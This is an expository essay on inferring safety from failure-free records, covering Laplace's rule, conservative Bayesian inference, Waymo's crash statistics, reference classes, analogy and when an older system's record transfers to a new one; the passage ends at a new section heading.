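The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace based his rule of succession on the prior assumption that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* uses without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next use fails. After 100 such uses this is about 1%, compared with 3% from the rule of three. Laplace's figure is lower because it is a best estimate, while the rule of three gives an upper limit.

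Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood why the sun rises. The rule is for someone who knows only the count, and an engineer assessing a machine usually knows more.

People who want to assume nothing in advance can still choose different priors. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's, puts more weight on failure probabilities near 0 and 1. After 100 clean uses it gives an estimate of about 0.5%, half of Laplace's. If the system had instead failed 50 times in 1,000 uses, the Jeffreys estimate would be 5.04% and Laplace's 5.09%. The choice of prior quickly becomes unimportant as failures accumulate, but it still matters for the clean record a maker hopes to have.

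In a Bayesian version of the rule of three that Browne discusses, the upper limit on the accident rate is 3/(*n* + *b*), where *n* is the number of clean uses (those without an accident) and *b* is roughly the number of clean uses that prior knowledge is worth. Someone with no background knowledge might set *b* at 1 and get a limit of about 3% after 100 clean uses. Someone whose knowledge of the design is worth 200 clean uses would get 1% from the same record. Both calculations can be correct, so the two should debate whether that knowledge justifies setting *b* at 200.

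*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should be "candid" rather than "conservative", putting everything they know into the prior instead of choosing one that looks cautious. Deliberate caution can backfire when someone uses the result in a later calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several upper limits on risk, and that comparing limits with estimates is misleading. For example, a new operation with no deaths in 50 patients has an upper limit of 6%, while an old one with 10 deaths in 1,000 patients has an estimated risk of 1%. Comparing these figures makes the new operation look worse, even though none of its patients died.

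### One failure in a billion hours

Three thousand trials without a failure are practical for many products, but some safety claims require far more. Aviation rules in the United States and Europe require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts this at a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that many hours.

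In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini called such requirements for software "ultra-high", meaning that a system could fall short of them and still pass any test that was practical to run. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached much the same conclusion in another paper that year. They also rejected the obvious workaround, which is to run several programs written by different teams and multiply their failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and proving that they do would take as much testing as proving the original claim.

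Littlewood and Strigini used Laplace's rule to show how little confidence a clean record justifies. Under this rule, the probability that the next *m* uses are all clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about one half when *m* equals *n*. An assessor who knows only that a system has run for 10,000 hours without failing should therefore give it an even chance of running for another 10,000, and about a 1% chance of lasting a million.

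Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation authorities accept evidence that software developers followed good practices, and don't ask for statistical proof that the software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good development as well as independent checks that include statistical testing. But it usually applies this approach to systems that don't individually need ultra-high reliability, because each is one of several layers of protection. Bishop and colleagues consider the nuclear approach more realistic, though it still depends on the layers not failing together.

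### How far must a driverless car drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

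That calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use other knowledge without overstating it. A Bayesian assessor would normally have to assign a probability to every possible death rate before looking at the record. Hardly anyone can defend all of these probabilities, and when the record contains few or no failures, the made-up ones can determine the answer. In the paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, and the rest is filled in in the way least favorable to the safety claim.

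In their example, the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The claim to test is only that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Of 100 car designs that the assessor judged this way, 90 would meet the hundredfold goal, and the least favorable assumption is that they only just meet it. The other 10 could have any death rate higher than that goal allows. For these, the least favorable assumption is that they are very slightly worse than human drivers, because a much worse car would probably have killed someone early and revealed the danger.

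If every design drives 69 million miles, about 89 of the 90 good designs and about 5 of the 10 bad ones will have no deaths. About 89 of the 94 designs with clean records are therefore good, so the assessor's confidence in such a design is 95%. In general, if θ is the prior confidence, *p* the death rate in the claim and *ε* the death rate in the goal, *n* clean miles multiply the prior odds θ/(1 − θ) by e<sup>(*p* − *ε*)*n*</sup>. To reach 95% confidence, the odds have to rise to 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues give the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the same formula.

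| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The 69 million miles are much weaker evidence than they seem. They raise confidence from 90% to 95%, a likelihood ratio of about 2, and the assessor had to be 90% confident already. In an online discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's developers defended this framing. He said that nobody develops a vehicle without taking plenty of precautions, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

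But the assessor needs grounds for the 90%. A car a hundred times safer than human drivers would have about one death per 9 billion miles, and establishing that rate from its record would take 27 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest building in a simple, separate safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify without understanding the machine learning that drives it. The assessor would then base confidence in the safety system on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Simulated driving could add to that confidence.

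This is the weakest part of the argument. Bishop and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, warn that a safety system can find dangerous situations hard to detect and resolve. They add that nobody can estimate how well it protects a particular car without studying it in that car. The fraction also can't be taken from older driverless cars, because no large group of them has driven billions of miles. Zhao and colleagues admit that justifying such strong prior beliefs needs further research. Until someone does it, the figure of 69 million miles applies only to an assessor who can justify those beliefs, and there may be no such assessor.

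The method has a useful limit. If the assessor can only defend the belief that the car is a hundred times safer than humans, no amount of driving without accidents will justify a claim that it is two hundred times safer, because under the least favorable prior, it is always possible that the car is only a hundred times safer.

A death also sharply increases the mileage the method requires. Once someone has died, the least favorable assumption about the good designs changes from barely meeting the goal to being almost perfect, because a death would then be nearly impossible unless the car was one of the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death per quadrillion miles, since tires and engines sometimes fail whatever the software does. With that floor, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles with only one death to support the same claim, instead of 69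 million with none. With a floor of one death per trillion miles, it requires about 0.9 billion. After a death, the choice of floor, which few people would have thought to argue about, therefore changes the required mileage by hundreds of millions of miles.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the least favorable prior depends on what the assessor wants to know. The least favorable prior for the probability that a car meets a safety claim differs from the one for its expected death rate, and using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic.

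Someone deciding privately whether to ride in the car should probably be candid and use everything they believe. The conservative method seems better for a maker's public safety claim, because the maker has an interest in choosing a prior that makes its product look safe, and outsiders can check a single number like the 90% more easily than a whole distribution.

### What Waymo's record supports

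Waymo now drives at a scale that seemed out of reach in 2016. It adds about 50 million miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it could cover RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. Its total through June 2026 was 271.3 million miles, just under RAND's figure.

The record does include at least one death, though. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him and drove off. Waymo may not have been at fault at all, but the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one too.

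The rule of three has equivalents for records with a few failures. The 95% bound is about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 7.8/*n* after three. The table applies this arithmetic to Waymo's published rates, treating the figures for human drivers as exact.

| Harm | Waymo crashes or deaths in 271.3 million miles | Expected for human drivers | 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 20% of the human rate |
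| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 13% of the human rate |
| Death | at least 1 | about 3 | 160% of the human rate |

Waymo's record can't yet show that its cars match human drivers on deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would have been 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly too high to show this. With one death, the company needs about 435 million miles, which it could reach in spring 2027 if nobody else dies. The national death rate is also a crude benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

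Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. Its figures imply a total of about three such crashes through March 2026 and still about three through June, so the cars apparently drove the 50 million miles in between without one. Human drivers would have had about eight in those miles. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 3,000.

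Luck can hardly explain the difference in injuries of any severity either, so the remaining doubt is whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. Without Waymo's adjustment for human crashes that go unreported, its cars still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The comparison may also favor Waymo because an empty car has nobody in it to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. If this were true everywhere and empty cars never injured anyone, which is surely too harsh on Waymo, the injury crash rate for its occupied cars would be double its overall rate. Even without the reporting adjustment, that would be only about half the human rate.

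Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans. The IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%.

Minor crashes are the most common and the hardest to compare. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) says that Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months. Many were trivial, and in 43% of the company's collisions the car's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. There are enough crashes to estimate Waymo's own rate precisely, but people rarely report such bumps, so there is no good human rate to compare it with. The IIHS study found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds overall, but 4% more in Austin.

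A lower accident rate than the average human's also doesn't mean that the software drives better than a careful person. Critics cited by Infobae point out that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars have. The average may be the right comparison for a passenger choosing between Waymo and an ordinary taxi, but not for a regulator who could require automatic emergency braking in every car.

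### When the arithmetic fails

The calculations so far assume a constant failure rate, independent uses, an unchanged system in unchanged conditions, and complete reporting. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a fleet of cars.

A failure rate can change because machines wear out. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, or 12,500 miles each. This provides a lot of evidence about new cars but very little about a part that tends to fail after 150,000 miles. Under the rule of three, a thousand cars driven for a month count as the same record as one car driven for a thousand months.

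Cumulative figures can also hide a recent change in safety, because each total includes all the earlier miles. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, after 220 million and after 271 million. Allowing for rounding, the reduction over the newest 50 million miles could have been between about 77% and 87%. Separate figures for each quarter would show a decline in safety much sooner.

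Some analysts treat improvement as evidence of safety, tracking disengagements, the moments when a human test driver takes over. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so a trend shows up quickly. Zhao and colleagues think it is wrong to base safety decisions on that trend. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly or miss a real danger, and as the car improves, they may come to trust it and watch it less closely. A company judged on disengagements also has a reason to discourage them. Most importantly, a system can improve on average while its latest update makes it worse, and an extrapolated trend wouldn't reveal this until the next failure.

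Updates complicate any accident count because, strictly, each change to a system starts a new record. How much of the old record still applies depends on what changed. No single version of Waymo's system has driven close to the total mileage. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that accidents make this worse, since a fatal crash may force the company to redesign the car, which makes the earlier data out of date.

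A long record without accidents can be very weak evidence of safety if failures tend to happen together. Suppose a taxi service fails on 1% of its rides. If the failures are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean rides in a row is about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose instead that every ride fails when there is thick fog, which happens one day in a hundred, and no ride fails on other days. If the service gives the 1,000 rides over ten days, the chance of a clean record is 90%, because the rides amount to ten trials rather than a thousand.

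Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how a clean record affects confidence when an assessor has some doubt that uses are independent. As the record grows, confidence rises at first, but past a certain length it falls, eventually to zero. This happens because the method assumes the worst case. A very long clean run is a little surprising for a good system that occasionally fails at random, whereas a bad system that fails in clusters can easily have one if conditions stay mild. The assessor can counter this by showing that the record includes the conditions, such as fog, that might cause a cluster of failures.

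If people notice and record only a fraction *r* of failures, a clean record gives a bound of 3/(*rn*) instead of 3/*n*. The maker needs twice the mileage for the same claim when half of all failures go unrecorded, and ten times the mileage when nine-tenths do. Deaths on public roads rarely go unrecorded, so incomplete reporting weakens claims about near misses and minor damage more than claims about deaths. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, says in Infobae's report that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

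Salako and Muhammad consider a program that checks each decision a driverless car makes and either allows it or intervenes. The program can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a basic log might accurately record that it failed without recording how. Their main result is that, as long as there are no failures, assessors with basic logs need the same number of clean decisions as assessors with detailed logs.

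After one failure, assessors using the basic log and the detailed log can reach very different conclusions. If a program made about 900 billion clean decisions before it failed, an assessor using the conservative method with the basic log would regain the original confidence after roughly 10 billion more clean decisions. With the detailed log, it could take about 10 trillion. If the assessor can't rule out that a good program would never make that kind of mistake, no number of clean decisions is enough, because a single mistake of that kind then counts as proof that the program isn't a good one. An assessor with only the basic log can miss this problem, because the failure could have been of the other kind.

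When a log doesn't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend avoiding false confidence by calculating the result for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest. It is better to record the type from the start, which for a driverless car means saving enough sensor data to work out later whether an intervention was necessary.

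## When does an older system's record count for a new one?

Waymo's older cars have a very good safety record. Before using any of their miles as evidence about the sixth generation, an assessor has to decide which similarities between the old and new cars matter.

### One aircraft, three accident rates

Suppose a manufacturer is about to launch the M200, a jet airliner derived from the M100, which has an excellent record. The M200 is the first airliner in which a new kind of computer moves the tail, replacing the cables that ran from the cockpit. The aircraft and its figures are invented.

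| Reference class | Fatal accidents per million flights | Expected in the M200's first two million flights |
|---|---|---|
| All passenger jets | 0.5 | 1 |
| Derivatives of models with excellent records | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Aircraft that introduced a new kind of control system | 3 | 6 |

All three rates could be accurate, even though the highest is thirty times the lowest. The manufacturer will prefer the rate in the second row, and its critics will prefer the one in the third.

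Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a flaw in frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class of cases. Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the main rival views have the same problem, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Using Bayes' rule therefore doesn't avoid it, because an assessor who starts from "80 of 100 new systems meet the claim" has already decided which systems to count among the 100.

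The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class here is "jets derived from an excellent model, with a new kind of control system", and the M200 may be its only member. If so, the assessor has to drop one of the descriptions to get a larger class, and the advice doesn't determine which one.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for any individual case. An insurer that covers hundreds of new machines can check whether its reference classes predict losses well overall and change them if they don't. A regulator deciding about the M200 has only one aircraft to judge, so it needs some other reason to prefer one row of the table.

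### Why counting similarities fails

The manufacturer might point out that the M200 shares 95% of its parts with the M100, but more similarities don't always make an analogy stronger. Logic textbooks say they do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that nobody has found an acceptable rule of this kind, because many similarities are irrelevant and some count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there might be life on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, yet the ancient planet was more likely to have had life, because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold. Similarly, if the M100 was safe despite a poor view from the cockpit, the same windows on the M200 are no evidence that it is safe.

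In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements for scientific analogies. The two systems must share observable properties, those properties must be causally connected to the one we want to infer, and there must be no known difference in anything essential to that connection. The M200 easily meets the first requirement. It meets the second for some accidents, because it shares the M100's engines, which are one cause of that model's low rate of engine failures. But it seems to fail the third, because M100 pilots kept control partly through the cables.

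The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hesse never defined "essential". If a new control system is an essential difference between two aircraft, her test excludes the M100's whole record, including the part about engines. The encyclopedia gives an example from geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which correctly suggests that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The analogy is good even though rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that look essential.

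Whether a difference between two systems is essential depends on the inference being drawn. Paul Bartha built this into his 2010 "articulation model". The person making the analogy first has to explain how the known features led to the result in the old case. The critic then looks for a feature in that explanation that the new case lacks. An explanation of engine failures might involve the turbine blades, the maintenance schedule and the operating temperatures but not the tail, whereas an explanation of loss of control would include the tail.

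Hesse's demand for a causal connection may also be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He inferred that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity, though he knew of no cause connecting this property to the twelve. His inference was reasonable, but he followed it with "Let the experiment be made." An analogy can justify testing an idea without making the idea probable enough to act on, but a manufacturer that cites the M100's record usually wants to do less testing.

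### Local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks the search for general criteria is hopeless. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that facts about the subject matter, not a universal pattern, justify each inference from experience, and that these facts hold only within some domain. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of an element generally agree in such properties. An inference of exactly the same form fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

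Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that analogies work the same way. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and merged with the lit area, as sunlit peaks do on earth at dawn, and he concluded that the moon has mountains. His conclusion depended on the fact that the dark patches were shadows, cast by light traveling in straight lines, much more than on the likeness between the earth and the moon. He could have made the same point with a person's nose in a room lit by a lantern. Without such a fact, a close resemblance can mislead. Because heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, physicists wrongly inferred that the total amount of heat never changes. Norton adds that warnings against "false analogies" are little use in advance, because we recognize the false ones only after learning more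 about the case.

For the M200, the assessor would look for a fact about both aircraft that keeps a particular kind of accident rare. Being made by the same company is too weak. For engine failures, it would be enough that both aircraft use the same engine from the same production line, at the same thrust and temperatures. For loss of control, the assessor would need something like a mechanical link in both aircraft that takes over whenever the computer stops and that pilots can fly with, which engineers can check.

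The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Norton's theory works well when the shared fact is obvious but gives no useful criteria for most analogies, where it isn't. The facts also come from experience. Our belief that samples of an element have the same properties rests on past samples, so Hume's problem seems to return when we try to justify that belief. Norton answers that if his theory can't stop this regress, it is no worse off than any other account. He also thinks the regress arises only because people look for universal rules, each of which needs another rule to justify it.

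The first criticism seems fair, but Bartha (2020), whose own model Norton rejects as too elaborate, agrees with him that no universal logic of analogy exists. Norton's theory at least changes what assessors argue about. If they disagree over whether the mechanical link works, they can go to the hangar and check it, whereas they could argue indefinitely over whether the M200 is "similar enough".

### Tracing the mechanism

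In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel studies the same problem in medicine and social science, where researchers extrapolate from rats to people or from an experiment in one town to another town. He describes two difficulties. First, the systems nearly always differ in some way that matters. Second, to know whether rats are a good model for people, we seem to need the facts about people that we were using the rats to discover. Steel calls this second difficulty the extrapolator's circle.

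His solution is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* also develops as an answer to both difficulties in animal research. The researcher works out the mechanism in the old system step by step, then compares the new system only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. If an early difference can affect the result only through a later step, comparing that later step is enough. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a mold poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers compared a few stages of how rats, mice and humans process the poison, without having to feed it to humans, and the results suggested that humans are more like rats.

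In the M100, the pilot pulls a lever, a cable moves, a hydraulic piston pushes and the tail surface tilts. The M200 replaces the cable with sensors and a computer but keeps the piston and everything after it. The manufacturer could feed recordings from a million M100 flights to the new computer and check that it would move the piston just as the cable did. If it always does, the engineers can ignore the differences before the piston in those situations, and they have learned something about the M200 without first flying it a million times.

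However, the new computer may fail in ways that a cable cannot. It might freeze, or two of its sensors might disagree, and no M100 recording contains either event because the M100 had no such sensors. Process tracing is only meant to carry over knowledge of mechanisms that both systems have, so the M100's record provides no evidence about new ways an accident could happen. The manufacturer has to find those by analyzing the design and then test them separately.

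Even when a new aircraft shares 95% of its parts with an old one, most of the uncertainty about its safety can remain. Suppose that the M100 has 0.10 fatal accidents per million flights, of which engines, structure, weather and maintenance account for 0.08 and the control system for 0.02. If the shared causes carry over perfectly, the assessor can use the 0.08 but knows nothing yet about the new control system. By the rule of three, even three million flights without a control failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the new control system causes at most one fatal accident per million flights, a limit ten times the M100's total rate.

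### What engineering standards require

One compromise between a universal rule and no rule is to write criteria for a single field, as archaeologists have done for comparisons between ancient and living cultures. Engineers did something similar for the argument that a component is "proven in use". *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) lists the typical situations in which this argument is used. A company may want to put an ordinary commercial component into a safety system, or to reuse a product certified under another standard or for a less dangerous job.

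IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, allows a component's past record to count for a new use only if the component has a narrow and clearly specified function. The company must have documents on how one specific version was used, and these must show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the new job. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close to them, and the company must analyze and test the effect of any differences.

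The standard ranks safety functions by integrity level, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. An annex proposes a simple statistical test for software, although Schäbe and Braband describe it as controversial. For SIL 1, the test requires 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. This figure again follows from the rule of three, since SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

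ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, requires the carmaker to define the component, analyze every change to it or its surroundings since the record began, and count the incidents in the field that could have endangered someone. For the most dangerous functions, the limit is one such incident per billion hours. To show that a component meets this limit with the 70% confidence the standard uses, the carmaker needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without an incident, which a million cars driven 400 hours a year would accumulate in three years. Reaching 95% confidence would take three billion hours.

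The European railway signaling standard EN 50129 gives a much smaller number. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, its 2003 edition recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, together with a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes. About 57 units running continuously would reach a million hours in two years. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard doesn't explain where these figures come from.

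By the rule of three, a million hours without a dangerous failure show, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen at most once per 333,000 hours. SIL 3 allows one per 10 million hours and SIL 4 one per 100 million, so the record is 30 times too short for SIL 3 and 300 times too short for SIL 4. The recommendation therefore can't rest on the rule of three. It makes sense as one safeguard among many, on top of evidence that the developers worked carefully, but a million hours alone is far from sufficient proof of SIL 4.

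### When a service record is a fair sample

Schäbe and Braband tried to derive the conditions for a proven-in-use argument mathematically. It isn't obvious that software has a failure rate, because a program without random elements does the same thing every time it receives the same sequence of inputs. They assume that each fault causes a failure only when some situation triggers it. If the situations the software encounters are random, each fault causes failures at irregular intervals. When many such streams of failures are combined, each rare and independent of the others, the total comes close to a Poisson process, in which failures occur at random at a constant average rate. This holds for a wide range of patterns in the individual streams, just as the average of many independent measurements tends toward a bell curve. The rule of three and most reliability statistics depend on that constant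 rate.

The result requires that no fault be triggered often, that one fault not set off another, and that the mix of situations stay the same over time. It also assumes that operators restart the software after a failure and carry on. Schäbe and Braband therefore conclude that the environment behind the record must be typical of the intended use, and that all the components in the record must be alike. Somebody must be able to observe every failure and must record it. The record must also show each unit's hours of use, when it was out of service, and when its owner stopped using it. These are the conditions for a good statistical sample. Schäbe and Braband applied them to two well-known cases in which previously used software caused harm, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the Ariane 5 rocket, and found that the earlier use would not have justified a safety claim in either case.

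Schäbe and Braband argue that even a bug fix usually turns software into a different component. A company that fixes faults promptly therefore keeps resetting its record, and would build up a longer one by leaving them alone. Driverless cars change even more often than railway signals do, and companies keep introducing them in new cities. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) call changes in how often each situation arises a major challenge for every argument of this kind.

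### No worse than the old one

When a system or the place it is used changes, engineers often argue that the new one is no worse than the old. European transport safety has the principle "globally at least equivalent", and American regulators compare many new medical devices with older ones. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, point out that such principles don't determine how much the belief that something is no worse should raise confidence. In practice, assessors tend to count the old record in full or discard it.

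A paper from the University of Warwick considers an intermediate case, in which a driverless car has driven through one winter and the same car, unchanged, will now drive in the same city in summer. The researchers count scenarios, which are short sequences of events in traffic, and ask whether the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. In their example, which uses conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor is 80% confident for each season that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. To justify the 90%, they suppose that 14% of winter scenarios are difficult, compared with 9% in summer.

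Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. If a car has already completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure, those 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further winter driving adds progressively less.

A group of 100 imaginary cars that fits the assessor's beliefs shows why. In summer, 80 of them meet the stricter goal, and in the least favorable case the other 20 just miss the claim. As many as 10 of those 20 could be worse in summer than in winter, perhaps because low sun blinds their cameras. Such cars might never fail in winter, so no amount of winter driving would expose them. Winter driving can only rule out the other 10, which fail at least as often in winter as in summer. That would leave 80 good cars and 10 bad ones, which only summer driving can tell apart.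 With 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence can't exceed about 90.5%, however long the winter record is. The paper's 89.9% is already close to that limit.

The shape of this curve is more reliable than the exact percentages. The paper omits its proof, and the printed assumptions give a starting confidence of 82.7% instead of 84.4%. The 90% is also a judgment, which is plausible because summer has fewer difficult scenarios. But the car might handle rain well and sunlight badly, in which case counting difficult scenarios would be misleading.

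### The paradox of the encouraging belief

Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to deaths per mile in 2020 and got a result that looks absurd. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that version A of a driverless car meets the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method then requires 69 million miles without a death, and version A has driven them. The company releases version B, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. How far B must drive without a death depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 100%, 99% and 80%, and the others follow from their formula.

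| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than version A, all of A's miles count for B. But an assessor who is 80% confident of this, and has 69 million clean miles from A, needs about 170 million more from B. Version A needed only 69 million with no earlier record to draw on, so it seems that the assessor would do better to ignore A's record.

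The paradox disappears when we look at what the assessor believes about B. Among 100 imaginary pairs of versions, A meets the goal in 90, and B is no worse than A in 80. These groups must overlap in at least 70 pairs, and the least favorable assumption is that they overlap in exactly 70.

| Version A | Version B | Pairs at the start | Pairs left after A's 69 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|---|
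| Just meets the goal | Just meets the goal | 70 | 69.5 |
| Slightly worse than humans | Slightly worse than humans | 10 | 4.7 |
| Almost perfect | Slightly worse than humans | 20 | 20 |

After A's test drive, B is good in 69.5 of the remaining 94.2 pairs, or about 74%, whereas A began its own test at 90%. B needs more testing than A did because the assessor starts out less confident in it, and A's miles can't make up for this because they provide no evidence about the bottom row.

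An assessor can therefore "start afresh" with 69 million miles only if they are 90% confident in B on its own merits, for instance because engineers have verified B's safety system as thoroughly as A's. The assessor in the example never claimed that. Zhao and colleagues explain that the strong belief in A's design has been replaced by a weaker belief that B is probably no worse. They add that discarding knowledge may be unwise, but that comparing the results with and without it can be informative. An assessor who has good grounds for confidence in B should state that confidence as a separate belief, as the Warwick model does by giving summer its own 80%.

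More driving in the old version hardly helps. With 80% confidence that B is no worse, their formula always requires at least about 160 million miles in B, and the requirement starts to rise again after roughly 350 million clean miles in A. A record that long starts to point to an almost perfect A rather than one that merely meets the goal, and the almost perfect cases are in the bottom row, where B is bad. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. With 99% confidence, B needs no testing for a certain range of mileage in A, but the requirement returns if A's mileage goes far enough beyond that range.

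Being 80% confident that the new version is no worse leaves a 20% chance that it is worse, with no limit on how much worse. Suppose engineers could show that the update multiplies the death rate by ten at most. The bottom row would then be impossible, because an almost perfect car that became ten times worse would still be far safer than human drivers. By the same least favorable reasoning, B's requirement would drop from about 170 million miles to under 70 million. For a maker with a good old system, it may be easier to limit the damage a change could do than to become a little surer that it does none.

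### Conditions for transfer

An older system's record supports a safety claim about a new one to the extent that an assessor can defend the following:

1. The claim is about a particular kind of failure. A record can transfer for engine failures and not for loss of control, so a single verdict on the whole system is usually too coarse.
2. Someone can explain why the old system rarely failed in that way, and has checked that the explanation also holds for the new one. Shared parts and a shared name are not enough. For Waymo's sixth generation, this means showing that 13 cameras cover what 29 did, including when one of them is dirty or broken.
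3. The old system met the situations that the new one will meet, about as often. Where only the frequencies differ, the assessor can recalculate the rate for the new mix, provided that the record shows separate results for each situation.
4. The maker has listed every change, down to minor ones, and engineers have looked for new ways to fail that each change makes possible. For these the old record counts as zero miles, however long it is.
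5. People could observe the old system's failures and recorded them, along with how much each version ran.
6. The old record would be long enough to support the claim about the old system itself. A million hours that cannot establish SIL 4 for last year's component cannot establish it for this year's.
7. The assessor has said how likely it is that the new system is no worse, and how much worse it could be if that turns out to be wrong. In the example of the two car versions, anyone less than about 95% sure that B was no worse, with no limit on the damage and no separate grounds for trusting B, needed more new miles than A had needed from the start.

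If the second or fourth condition fails, the old record may still be a good reason to begin testing the new system, as Franklin's list was a good reason to put up a metal rod.

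## Why have new systems failed despite good records behind them?

Experienced engineers on large, heavily reviewed projects have overlooked the conditions that must hold for an older system's good record to apply to a new one, sometimes because the older system had worked so well. Four well-documented examples are the failures of a rocket, a radiotherapy machine, an airliner and a space shuttle.

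### The same software on a different path

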